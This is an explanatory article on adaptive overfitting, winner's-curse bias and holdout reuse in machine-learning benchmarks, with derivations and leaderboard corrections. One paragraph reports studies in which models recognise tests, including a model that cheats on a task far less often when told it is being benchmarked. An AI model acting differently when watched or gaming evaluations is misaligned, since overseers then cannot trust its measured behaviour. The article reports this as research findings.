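# Adaptive overfitting: what happens to a test when its results guide which model is chosen

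## What a score on held-out data tells you, and how reuse changes it

Developers usually judge a machine-learning model by its score on a fixed set of test items kept apart from the training data. The score is a fair estimate of how the model would do on new data, provided that nobody used the test items to arrive at the model. In practice, developers look at the score, change something, test again, and publish whichever model scored best. The published score then tends to be higher than the model would get on new items of the same kind. This excess is called adaptive overfitting, and it can arise even if no developer or training program ever sees a test item.

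Researchers worried about adaptive overfitting long before it had a mathematical theory. Richard Duda and Peter Hart, who worked on pattern recognition, called it "training on the testing data", according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Dwork, Feldman and colleagues founded the theory in 2015 and summarise that work in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*.

### A team and its thousand questions

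Suppose a team is building a model that answers customers' questions. The team randomly selects 1,000 questions that customers asked last year, writes down the right answers, and keeps the questions and answers out of training. These 1,000 items are the evaluation set, or holdout. The first model gets 800 of them right, so it scores 80.0%.

The team wants to know the model's population score, the average it would get on unlimited fresh questions from the same source, rather than its score on those 1,000 questions in particular. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, write the population score as V(A) = E[s(A, W)], where A is the model, W is one random draw from the source and s is the score on that draw, between 0 and 1. Much of the literature counts mistakes instead of right answers and uses the terms test error and true loss, so lower is better,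 but nothing else changes.

The team makes one query each time it runs a model on the evaluation set and a person or program receives the result. For example, Sun and colleagues study AI agents that propose changes to themselves. Software keeps a change if the score goes up, so no person needs to see the result. Selection is any use of such results to decide which model to build, keep or publish. The candidates may be entirely different models or checkpoints, which are saved states of a single model from different moments in its training.

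Researchers commonly choose a model using the same data that supplies its published score. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, point to the official example code for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The code scores the model on the validation split after every pass through the training data and keeps the best checkpoint, so a training run of 90 passes queries that split 90 times. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, researchers commonly report their final results on the same split because the organisers withhold the labels of the official test set.

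### One model, fixed in advance

Take the easy case, in which the team settled on its model before it drew the questions. Each question then behaves like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "right" with a probability equal to the population score, and the reported score is the average of 1,000 independent tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits how often such an average strays. For n items and any margin ε,

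P(|score − population score| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2ε²n).

Call the chance of error that the team will tolerate δ, set the right-hand side equal to it, and solve for the margin:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ln 40 is about 3.69, and the square root of 3.69/2,000 is about 0.043. So in at least 95% of draws the score is within 4.3 percentage points of the population score, and the team's 80.0% gives a range of 75.7% to 84.3%. The inequality is loose because it holds for any model and any source of questions. The usual normal approximation for a score near 80% gives a margin of about 2.5 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

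Published results often omit even this. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks (public evaluation sets with a scoring rule) for language models. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### A thousand models, fixed in advance

Now let the team train k models first and only then unlock the questions, scoring all k in one go. Each model has its own small chance of a misleading score. The probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (this is the union bound), so Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, simply multiply Hoeffding's limit by k:

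P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k·exp(−2ε²n),

and with probability at least 1 − δ every one of the k scores lies within

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

of its population score. For the team's 1,000 questions and δ = 0.05 the margin is 4.3 points for one model, 5.5 for ten, 6.4 for a hundred and 7.3 for a thousand. A million models would push it only to 9.4. The number of models sits inside a logarithm, which is why it does so little harm.

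Two features of this bound matter later. It does not require the models to be independent of one another; they can be near copies. It also covers whichever model the team picks from the list, the top scorer included, because all k scores keep within the margin at once. (The top score does still run high on average, the effect known as the winner's curse.)

Testing a fixed list of models therefore takes relatively few questions. The team would need a shared set of about 2,900 questions to give 1,000 models the same 4.3-point margin of error that a single model gets from 1,000 questions. Writing 1,000 fresh questions for each model would take a million. In general, according to Dwork and colleagues, the number of items must grow with the logarithm of the number of queries if the analyst fixed the queries beforehand, and in direct proportion to it if every query gets fresh data.

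### The step that fails

Real teams do not work from a fixed list. This one sees 80.0%, changes the training recipe, sees 80.9%, keeps the change and tries something similar. Blum and Hardt describe the process with a formula in which the next model is a function of what came before:

f_t = A(f_1, R_1, …, f_{t−1}, R_{t−1}).

Here f_t is the model at step t, the R's are the earlier scores, and A stands for the team and all its habits. A model or query is adaptive when it depends on earlier answers. The earlier scores came from the evaluation set, so the new models are, as Sun and colleagues put it, "functions of the evaluation set".

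That breaks the coin-tossing argument, because Hoeffding's inequality requires the test items to be drawn at random, independently of the model. In the adaptive case, results on the 1,000 questions guided the team towards the new model, so those questions will tend to suit it better than a fresh draw would. The union bound does not fix this as it stands, because it combines k statements that each hold only for a model chosen before the draw.

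Even a single query can inflate a score. Suppose all the questions are yes-or-no and the first model performs at chance, so it is right on exactly half of all possible questions. The team scores it on the evaluation set and reverses all its answers if the score is below 50%. The resulting model's population score is still exactly 50%. Yet its score on the evaluation set can never be below 50%, and over many repetitions of the exercise it averages about 51.3%. A chance-level model fixed in advance would score below 50% nearly half the time. The extra 1.3 points come from the team's use of one score, without anyone reading the questions.

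A union bound over two models is enough to fix this case, because whatever the first score was, the final model could only have been the original or its reverse, and both existed before the draw. But a score on 1,000 questions can take 1,001 values, and a team might respond to each with a different next model. After two rounds, the team could have tested any of more than a million models, although it tested only a handful. To be valid, a union bound has to cover every model the scores could have led to, including those the team never built.

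According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021), the error of a score on a test set of N items shrinks like 1/√N for one untouched model and like √(log t / N) for t models designed beforehand. For the last of t adaptive models, the error can in the worst case be on the order of √(t/N), and someone who deliberately exploits the feedback can produce an error that large. Hoeffding's inequality therefore no longer guarantees that a team's score is accurate, but the score may still be close to correct, and experiments are needed to measure how far off such scores are in practice.

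Adaptivity is also different from the more familiar problem of running many tests, though the two are easy to confuse. Picking the best of several candidates in one round favours lucky ones, and testing over many rounds gives more chances of a mistake, but Sun and colleagues note that both would happen even if every round used fresh data. The standard corrections for multiple comparisons account for both effects using the number of tests. They assume that each candidate is independent of the data used to test it, so they do not cover candidates based on earlier results from the same data.

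Experimenters can't observe a population score directly, so they need a stand-in. Fregonara and colleagues tune one model on the test set and another on a separate validation set, score both on the test set, and take the difference. If the two methods find equally good models on average, the average difference equals the inflation. Arora and Zhang call much the same quantity meta-overfitting error.

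### Other ways for a score to mislead

A reported score can be a poor guide for reasons unrelated to selection, and the remedies differ. It helps to consider how the same model would score if the team wrote another 1,000 questions from the same source.

With adaptive overfitting, the score would tend to fall on new questions. The same would happen with contamination, where test items or their answers got into the training data, so the two faults are often confused, but their mechanisms are quite different. A contaminated model can recite test items from memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that a public model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, complete with their reference solutions, though none of that text was in its input. The team's model cannot recite its test questions because they stayed in the safe and were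 never in its training data.

Successfully keeping the test items secret prevents contamination but not adaptive overfitting, which requires only the scores. A score with 1,001 possible values can carry up to about ten bits of information about the hidden set, and each query can give the team more. The same thing happens in competitions on the platform Kaggle, where the organisers withhold the test labels. Blum and Hardt report numerous complaints on Kaggle's forums that scores on the public leaderboard were inflated compared with the final ones.

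A change in the kind of data is a different matter. Say the company launches a new product and customers start asking about it. The model does worse on this year's questions, but its population score on last year's kind of question has not moved, and another 1,000 questions from the old source would show no fall. The difficulty comes when researchers build a new test set to check for overfitting and cannot be sure that it matches the old one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new photographs for an old benchmark and restricted themselves to images uploaded in a similar period, since cars and mobile phones had changed in appearance over the decade. They split the difference between a model's old and new results into three parts:

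old − new = (old − population, old source) + (population, old source − population, new source) + (population, new source − new).

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which is what Recht and colleagues call the amount added by selection on the old test set. The second is the effect of the changed data, and the third is the ordinary sampling error of the new test, which Hoeffding's inequality does bound. For a single model, only the total can be measured, so they had to compare many models, developed over many years, to judge which bracket was responsible for it.

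Sometimes the test measures the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score is evidence for the claim people base on it. Their example is a benchmark that borrows its questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Such exams use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how well a model would handle awkward ones. Fresh AIME questions would not expose the problem, because the population score accurately measures performance on AIME questions, not on arithmetic more generally.

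Adaptive overfitting can also be confused with a model recognising a test and behaving differently because of it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. There is also some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the top of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

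A result like that would make a safety score too high, but scores can also be too low. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved on a test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in roughly comparable real use. All six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In many runs, the model guessed the test's purpose wrongly. Models succeeded in 22.8% of the runs where they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, against 61.3% of those where they guessed right. The direction of adaptive overfitting is more predictable, since on average it moves the reported score towards whatever the team was selecting for. Fresh items remove adaptive overfitting, but a model that recognises tests will recognise the fresh items too, unless they look more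 like real use than the old ones did.

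## Picking the best of many noisy scores

Suppose the team has ten finished models and a fresh set of 500 questions. It runs every model once and reports the top score. No model depends on an earlier result, so the process isn't adaptive, and each score taken alone is a fair estimate. But the top score is too high on average. A model can come first because it is good or because these particular questions happened to suit it, so the winner tends to have had some luck. This effect is called the winner's curse, and *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1971 paper on auctions for oil leases, where the highest bidder is often the company that most overestimated the oil.

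### How large the excess is

Let all ten models have a population score of exactly 80%. On 500 questions the standard error, which is the typical distance of a score from the population score, is

σ = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points. With this many questions a score behaves much like 80% + σZ, where Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Assume for now that the models' errors are independent. The highest of k scores is then 80% plus σ times the highest of k draws, so

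expected excess = σ · E_k,

where E_k is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. To find it, write Φ(x) for the chance that one draw falls below x. All k draws fall below x with probability Φ(x)^k. Differentiating gives the probability density of the maximum, and averaging x over that density gives

E_k = k ∫ x · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k−1) dx,

with φ for the bell curve itself. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general formula, which covers every rank as well as the first. A computer evaluates the integral easily: E_k is 0 for one candidate, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten, 2.25 for fifty and 3.24 for a thousand.

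The team should therefore expect its top score to be about 2.8 points too high with ten candidates and 4.0 points too high with fifty. With ten, it would typically report 82.8% for a model that gets 80% of new questions right. Even with a thousand candidates, the excess would be only 5.8 points, because E_k never exceeds √(2 ln k), which grows slowly with k. The same slow growth kept the union bound useful.

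### Shared luck and real differences

The models all answer the same 500 questions, so their errors are not independent. If the draw contains many easy questions, every score goes up. Let ρ be the correlation between any two models' errors, and split each error into a shared part W and a private part Z_i:

score_i = 80% + σ · ( √ρ · W + √(1−ρ) · Z_i ).

W is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect which one wins, and it averages zero. The expected excess therefore depends only on each model's private part, and becomes σ · √(1−ρ) · E_k. For ten candidates, it falls from 2.8 points to 1.9 if ρ is 0.5, and to 0.9 if ρ is 0.9. Checkpoints from one training run tend to make the same mistakes, so their ρ should be high. But the reported score still includes the shared luck. Each score still has a standard error of 1.8 points, and an easy set of questions can raise all ten scores at once.

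The excess is also smaller when the candidates truly differ, because a clearly better model can usually win without a lucky score. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, simulated three candidates with evenly spaced true values. On average, the winner's estimate was too high by 0.85 standard errors when the true values were equal, 0.54 when neighbours were one standard error apart, 0.21 at a gap of two, and 0.07 at a gap of three. The best candidate won 73% of the time at a gap of one standard error and 98% at three. Their original 2006 article gave an excess of only 0.22 at a gap of one because of a mistake in the simulation, so readers of the uncorrected version will think that modest differences remove most of the excess.

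In an example from Xu and colleagues, two models with population scores of 50.0% and 50.5% answer 500 questions. The winning score is about 1.25 points too high on average, and the weaker model wins 43% of the time. If the population scores are 50% and 60%, the excess drops to less than a hundredth of a point. So the winner's curse matters most when the candidates have similar population scores, as they usually do near the top of a leaderboard or late in a project.

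### Checkpoints chosen on 36 questions

Small tests have large standard errors, but developers often use them to choose checkpoints because they have to run the tests many times. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes training a four-billion-parameter language model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. He initially chose among its checkpoints using about 36 questions from each of several datasets. One checkpoint had peak scores of 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on NQ, but it scored 55.6% and 35.0% on 500 questions from each dataset. The larger test also changed the ranking of some neighbouring checkpoints.

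With 36 questions and a true score near 50%, the 95% margin is about 16 points either way. Verma points out that this is wider than most of the gaps he was trying to judge. With 500 questions, the margin is 4.4 points. The formula above gives a rough check on whether selection could explain the falls. If the true TriviaQA score is 55.6%, the standard error on 36 questions is 8.3 points, and a fall of 11.1 points is about what one would expect after picking the best of seven equally good checkpoints with independent errors. The fall on NQ would require picking from only three. However, selection may not explain all of the falls. Verma also has a second set of results on 500 questions per dataset, in which the same model averages 23.1% instead of 30.8%. He has not worked out why, but lists differences in the test split, the search tool and the extraction of answers as possible causes. His final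 version of the training method was the best of its family in both sets.

*BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for humanoid robots, has a similar comparison on a larger scale. Each training run leaves about 20 checkpoints, and each checkpoint gets 100 attempts at a task. The best checkpoint's success rate exceeds the average of the last five by 5.5 to 13.6 points, depending on the training method. Twenty equally good checkpoints with success rates near 50% and independent errors would give an excess of about 9 points, so luck could account for much of this gap, but not all of it. On the task of closing a dishwasher, one method's runs peak at 97.0% on average and end at 27.2%, so the robots really did get worse late in training. The benchmark's main results use the average of the last five checkpoints, so the choice of checkpoints doesn't depend on their scores.

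### Correcting a leaderboard without new questions

The formula σ · √(1−ρ) · E_k assumes equally good candidates and a single known correlation, and a real leaderboard has neither. Xu and colleagues instead estimate the excess from the leaderboard's own results, using a method called the m-out-of-N bootstrap. It treats the benchmark's N tasks as the whole population, so each model's score on all N tasks counts as its "true" score. One can then draw smaller tests from those tasks and measure how far the winner's score on each one exceeds its true score.

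1. Make a table with one row for each task and one column for each model, holding the model's result on the task.
2. Draw m rows at random, putting each row back before drawing the next. Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9, which is 268 for 500 tasks. Taking whole rows keeps the models' shared luck intact.
3. Rank the models on the drawn rows. Take the winner's score there and subtract the same model's score on all N tasks.
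4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because a test with fewer tasks is noisier than the full one. Subtract the result from the published top score.

The same steps give an adjustment for second place, third place and so on. The ordinary bootstrap, which draws N rows instead of m, corrects too little. Two equally good models will get slightly different published scores by chance, and the ordinary bootstrap treats that gap as a real difference in ability. Drawing only m rows adds enough noise to hide accidental gaps but not real ones. Xu and colleagues prove that the remaining bias shrinks faster than 1/√N as the benchmark grows. But if m is very small, the noise hides real gaps too and the method corrects too much.

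The draws also show how secure the order is. Xu and colleagues count how often each model finished first, second, third and so on, and call the resulting table the rank probability matrix. Cutting off 10% at each end gives a model's 80% rank interval. They then go down the leaderboard and put models in the same tier as long as all their intervals share at least one rank. They call all of this RULER and want leaderboards to publish it beside the raw ranking.

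SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from real software projects. Its leaderboard of 27 February 2026 had 173 entries, each a language model together with the software that runs it as an agent. Two entries tied for the lead at 79.2%, and RULER lowers both by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. The adjustment for first place alone is 1.12 points, and 0.9 is the average over the two tied places. If all 173 entries had been equally good with independent errors, the formula would have given an excess of about 4.9 points. The adjustment is much smaller because the entries share some of their luck and differ in real ability.

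The order at the top is much less certain than the scores make it look. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place entry came first in 26.4%. Thirteen entries fall in the leading tier. During 2025 the top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times. Seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points, so any one of the seven could have been luck.

Xu and colleagues did the same for 14 benchmarks in all, including variants of SWE-bench, Tau2's customer-service scenarios, and two benchmarks on which an AI model grades the answers, AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench.

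| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score (%) | Adjusted (%) | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Bash-only | 500 | 41 | 76.80 | 75.71 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 510 | 12 | 36.47 | 35.84 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.67 | 71.17 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.30 | 43.43 | 4 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
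| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.21 | 82.01 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.83 | 77.29 | 3 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |
| LiveBench, pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.56 | 77.44 | 1 |
| LiveBench Coding | 128 | 81 | 86.72 | 85.61 | 2 |
| LiveBench Language | 140 | 81 | 69.81 | 67.91 | 4 |
| LiveBench Instruction Following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |

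The adjustment exceeds one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks. The two largest adjustments, 3.9 and 3.1 points, are on the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks. From the SWE-bench Verified results, Xu and colleagues estimate that a similar leaderboard would need about 630 tasks to cut the expected excess to one point and about 2,500 to cut it to half a point.

### How well the correction works

Nobody knows the models' population scores, so Xu and colleagues tested the method in two indirect ways. In the first, they split each benchmark's tasks at random into halves, ranked the models on one half, and scored the winner on the other, which hadn't been used to choose it. They repeated this 200 times for each of 14 benchmarks. On average, the winner's score on the first half was 2.38 points too high, and the correction reduced the error to 0.73 points. Half a benchmark has about 1.4 times the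 bias of a whole one, so 2.38 points overstates the bias on the full leaderboards. The results varied by benchmark. The error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18 on SWE-bench Verified but only from 7.8 to 3.2 on LiveBench Instruction Following, and on Tau2 Airline the method overcorrected by 1.6 points.

For the second test they simulated 100 leaderboards resembling SWE-bench Verified, setting the population scores themselves. The winner's score was too high by 1.41 points on average before correction and by 0.21 after it. The ordinary bootstrap left an average excess of 0.46 points. Empirical Bayes, which pulls every score towards a common average, left 1.10. Repeatedly splitting the tasks left only 0.06, but its adjustments varied more from one leaderboard to the next. None of these methods can measure how lucky a particular winner was. The correction removes the average excess but not the ordinary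 sampling error, so the typical error of the winner's score, counting misses in both directions, fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55.

The method can also lower a score that needs almost no correction. In the example of two models 10 points apart, the true excess is close to zero, but the method still subtracts about 0.18 points.

### What the correction assumes

The method assumes that tasks are independent draws from one source, but tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects, and tasks from the same project may be hard or easy together. When Xu and colleagues let each project's tasks vary as a block, the adjustment for first place barely changed, from 1.12 to 1.16 points, but the leading tier shrank from 13 entries to four.

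Each score must also be right on average before selection. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the matching of refugees to cities so that no policy could do better than random placement. A common evaluation method, which uses a predictive model to estimate how people would have fared elsewhere, still estimated employment gains of around 60%. They also show that splitting the data does not reliably fix this, because the predictive models can have systematic errors that a policy exploits. A benchmark score is a plain average of results, so it avoids this problem if the grading is correct. Where an AI model does the grading, selection favours whichever models the grader overrates, and testing on new questions with the same grader would not reveal the error.

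The bootstrap assumes a fixed pool of models, which is the assumption that matters most for adaptive overfitting. Each draw ranks the same 173 entries on a different mix of tasks. If the original 500 tasks had been different, developers would have seen different scores along the way and built different entries, which the bootstrap cannot reproduce. It also leaves out models that developers tested but never submitted, such as the private variants on Chatbot Arena. Xu and colleagues list adaptive submissions and selective reporting as further sources of bias. Their estimate of 0.9 points for SWE-bench Verified covers only the luck from a single round of ranking, and any adaptive overfitting would add to it.

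## How feedback between queries multiplies the error

When a team picks the best of several finished models, its reported score is inflated by only that model's luck on the test. If the team instead uses earlier test results to build a new model, it can combine the luck of all the earlier models, and the score can be far more inflated.

### Statistical queries and adaptive analysts

The theory treats a test score as one example of a statistical query. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, define a statistical query by a yes-or-no property q of a single data item. The correct answer is the share of the whole population that has the property:

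q(D) = E[q(x)], where x is a random draw from the source D.

A statistical query is a request for the fraction of a population that has a given property. The property might be "the question mentions a refund" or "the model gets this question right", and in the second case the correct answer is the model's population score. Hardt and Ullman note that one can rewrite almost any natural learning algorithm as a series of statistical queries, so results about these queries apply well beyond leaderboards.

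The analyst is whoever asks the queries, and a mechanism is any procedure that uses the n test items to answer them. An answer a to a query q is accurate if |a − q(D)| is at most some tolerance α. An ordinary test uses the simplest mechanism, which returns the average of q over the n items.

*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) measures an analyst's adaptivity in rounds, where a round is a batch of queries that do not depend on one another's answers. A list of queries fixed in advance takes one round. If each of k queries depends on the answer to the one before, they take k rounds, though two rounds are enough to produce a very misleading score.

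### Freedman's paradox

Statisticians encountered an older form of the problem in regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of variables. In a 1983 simulation, David Freedman generated variables with no relation to the outcome, kept those that looked significant, and fitted a regression to them on the same data. The regression seemed to find real relationships. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes this result, known as Freedman's paradox, as a demonstration of the effects of adaptive analysis.

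For example, suppose we have 1,000 people and 100 measurements that are unrelated to the outcome and to one another. Each measurement explains about 0.1% of the variation in the outcome by chance, so any ten chosen in advance would explain about 1%. The ten that fit best in this sample explain about 4%. A standard F-test assumes that the analyst chose the ten in advance, so it would put the probability of such a good fit arising by chance at less than one in 100,000.

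The test is wrong because it doesn't account for how the analyst arrived at those ten. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) notes more generally that standard significance levels don't reflect all the analyses someone could have run or skipped. Gelman and Loken call this the "garden of forking paths".

### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt describe a way to get the same effect from test scores alone. Suppose the evaluation set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, with each answer equally likely. An analyst who never reads the questions does the following:

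1. Make 400 random guesses. Each guess is a complete set of answers, with a coin toss deciding the answer to every possible question.
2. Submit all 400 and note their scores.
3. Keep each guess that scored at least 50%, and reverse every answer in each guess that scored less.
4. Submit a final set of answers that follows the majority of the 400 guesses on each question.

The standard deviation of a random guess's score is 0.5/√1,000, or 1.58 percentage points. The score's average distance from 50% is √(2/π) times that, or 1.26 points. So after step 3, each guess is right on about 51.26% of the test questions. Reversing a single chance-level model, as described earlier, gives the same gain of about 1.3 points.

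Of the 400 votes on one question, 205 are right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The majority is wrong only if fewer than 200 votes are right, which is about half a standard deviation below the average. Under a normal approximation, the chance of a correct majority is 69%, so the final submission scores about 69% on the evaluation set. It scores 50% on new questions, because the scores contained no information about their answers.

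If the analyst had reported only the best of the 400 guesses, the winner's curse formula would give an expected score of 54.7%. That score uses the luck of one guess, while the majority vote combines all 400, using each as a slightly reliable hint about the hidden answers.

The original attack drops the low-scoring guesses instead of reversing them, which wastes about half the votes and would give a final score of about 64%. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, improve the attack by giving more weight to guesses with more informative scores. If each vote counts in proportion to its score's distance from 50%, the final score here rises to about 74%. They also point out that only the final submission is adaptive, since the analyst can write all the random guesses before seeing any score.

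### Why the error grows like √(k/n)

With k guesses and n questions, the right votes on a question exceed k/2 by k/√(2πn) on average. The standard deviation of the vote count is √k/2. Dividing the first by the second gives the lead in standard deviations, so

final score ≈ Φ( √(2k/(πn)) ),

with Φ as in the formula for the winner's curse. Near zero, Φ rises with slope 1/√(2π). As long as k is well below n, therefore,

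excess ≈ (1/π) · √(k/n).

Quadrupling the number of guesses doubles the excess. The excess for the best of k unrelated guesses grows much more slowly, like √(log k / n).

| Random guesses | Best single guess (%) | Majority vote (%) | Score on new questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52 | 53 | 50 |
| 100 | 54 | 60 | 50 |
| 400 | 55 | 69 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 79 | 50 |
| 4,000 | 56 | 94 | 50 |

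The union bound gives the same rate from the other direction. The analyst makes 400 choices between keeping and reversing, so the final submission could be any of 2^400 sets of answers. A bound that covers all of them has a margin of

√( (k·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ),

which is 37 points for 400 guesses and δ = 0.05. The number of models is still inside a logarithm, but it now doubles with every query, so k itself ends up outside.

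Rounding the scores does little to stop the attack. Blum and Hardt prove that the √(k/n) growth persists even if each reported score is off by up to 1/√n, which is 3.2 points for 1,000 questions. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which is far too fine to hinder the attack. Blum and Hardt simulated a Kaggle contest with 12,000 hidden labels, 4,000 of which determined the public leaderboard. The attack did not need to know which 4,000. The leaderboard showed a strong improvement, while the error rate on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to one half.

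### What no mechanism can do after about n² queries

A mechanism can support many more queries than the plain average does by adding carefully chosen random noise to each answer, as the reusable holdout does. But Hardt and Ullman showed that, if one-way functions exist, no computationally efficient mechanism holding n items can accurately answer n^(3+o(1)) adaptively chosen queries, or roughly n³. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and their existence is a standard assumption in cryptography.

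Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered this to O(n²), meaning at most a constant times n². They proved two results:

- If one-way functions exist, no computationally efficient mechanism can accurately answer O(n²) adaptively chosen queries.
- If describing each data item takes on the order of n² bits, no mechanism can do so, even with unlimited computing power.

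"Accurately" is a weak requirement here. Answers run from −1 to 1, so a mechanism that ignored its data and always answered 0 would never be off by more than 1. Steinke and Ullman show that a mechanism can't guarantee an error within even 0.99 on any fixed share of the queries greater than one half.

The best known methods come close to this limit. Efficient mechanisms that add noise can answer about n² queries (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, 2026). Equivalently, the number of items must grow roughly as √k to support k adaptive queries, which *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) describes as exponentially more data than a fixed list of queries needs. Plain averages can become badly wrong much sooner, once k is comparable to n.

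The noise is essential if the analyst has unlimited computing power. Cohen and colleagues show, with a proof obtained using ChatGPT, that such an analyst can make any mechanism without randomness err by more than 0.1 within O(n log n) queries. The analyst starts with every set of test items the mechanism might hold and picks queries for which any accurate answer rules out a large share of those sets. Once few sets remain, the analyst knows enough about the test items to choose a query whose result on them is misleading about the wider population. If the analyst has limited computing power, a mechanism without randomness can still answer about n² queries accurately, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

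### Fingerprinting codes

The n² limit comes from a technique for catching film pirates. A company gives each customer a copy with a different pattern of hidden marks. Some customers combine their copies to disguise the source, but wherever all their copies carry the same mark, the pirated copy must carry it too. A fingerprinting code is a way to choose the marks so that the company can still trace at least one pirate. Steinke and Ullman use an interactive version, similar to a television series where the company traces pirates between episodes and cancels their subscriptions until no pirates are left.

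In the proof, the customers are the 2,000n possible data items, and the pirates are the n items the mechanism holds. Each query assigns a mark of +1 or −1 to every possible item, and the mechanism's answer corresponds to the pirated episode. If a query assigns +1 to every item, an accurate answer must be positive, so the mechanism cannot conceal which items it holds by answering at random.

The analyst keeps a running total for each possible item. The total rises when the mechanism's answer agrees with the item's mark and falls when it doesn't, by an amount that depends on how common the mark is. Over ℓ queries, the total for an item outside the sample drifts by about √ℓ, as in a random walk. The combined total for the n items in the sample grows in proportion to ℓ, or about ℓ/n per item. The sample stands out once ℓ/n exceeds √ℓ, which happens when ℓ exceeds n².

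When an item's total crosses a threshold, the analyst sets all later queries to zero on that item, so the mechanism can no longer use it. Eventually no useful items remain, and the mechanism's answers become guesses. Hardt and Ullman's earlier proof used ordinary fingerprinting codes, which recover one item at a time and need about n² queries for each, or about n³ in total.

A mechanism might get round this by computing a query's value on items it does not hold. To prevent that, the analyst encrypts the marks, and each data item contains the key to its own mark only. The proof needs one-way functions for this encryption. With keys of about n² bits, the encryption is secure even against unlimited computing power, which explains the condition in the second result.

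### Real developers are not attackers

The main objection to these results is that nobody develops models this way. Developers want a model that works, and they do not encrypt their queries. Feldman and colleagues themselves say that if the worst case were typical, the holdout method would be much less useful than it is.

Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023), in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, object more specifically that the analyst in the earlier proofs chooses the source of the data, and so has little reason to query a sample from it. They therefore split the attacker into a sampler, who chooses the source, and an analyst, who is told nothing about it. Efficient mechanisms are still limited to about n² queries, although the proof now requires public-key cryptography, a stronger assumption. The paper also shows that no attack built like the known ones can defeat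 a mechanism with unlimited computing power in this setting, so better mechanisms of that kind may exist. However, the queries remain as artificial as in the earlier proofs.

The n² bound also omits a very large constant factor. With the settings in Steinke and Ullman's construction, defeating every efficient mechanism that holds 1,000 items would take about four trillion queries. The bound describes how the limit grows with the number of items. It doesn't guarantee a team with 1,000 questions a million safe queries, or predict that the team's scores will become unreliable after that many.

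The worst case shows that any guarantee about plain scores requires either limits on the feedback or assumptions about how developers use it. Without these, nobody can promise that scores on 1,000 questions will stay accurate to within 5 points after 400 queries. The number of queries alone doesn't determine the error, since the same 400 guesses gave an excess of about 5 points when the analyst picked the best one and 19 when the analyst combined them.

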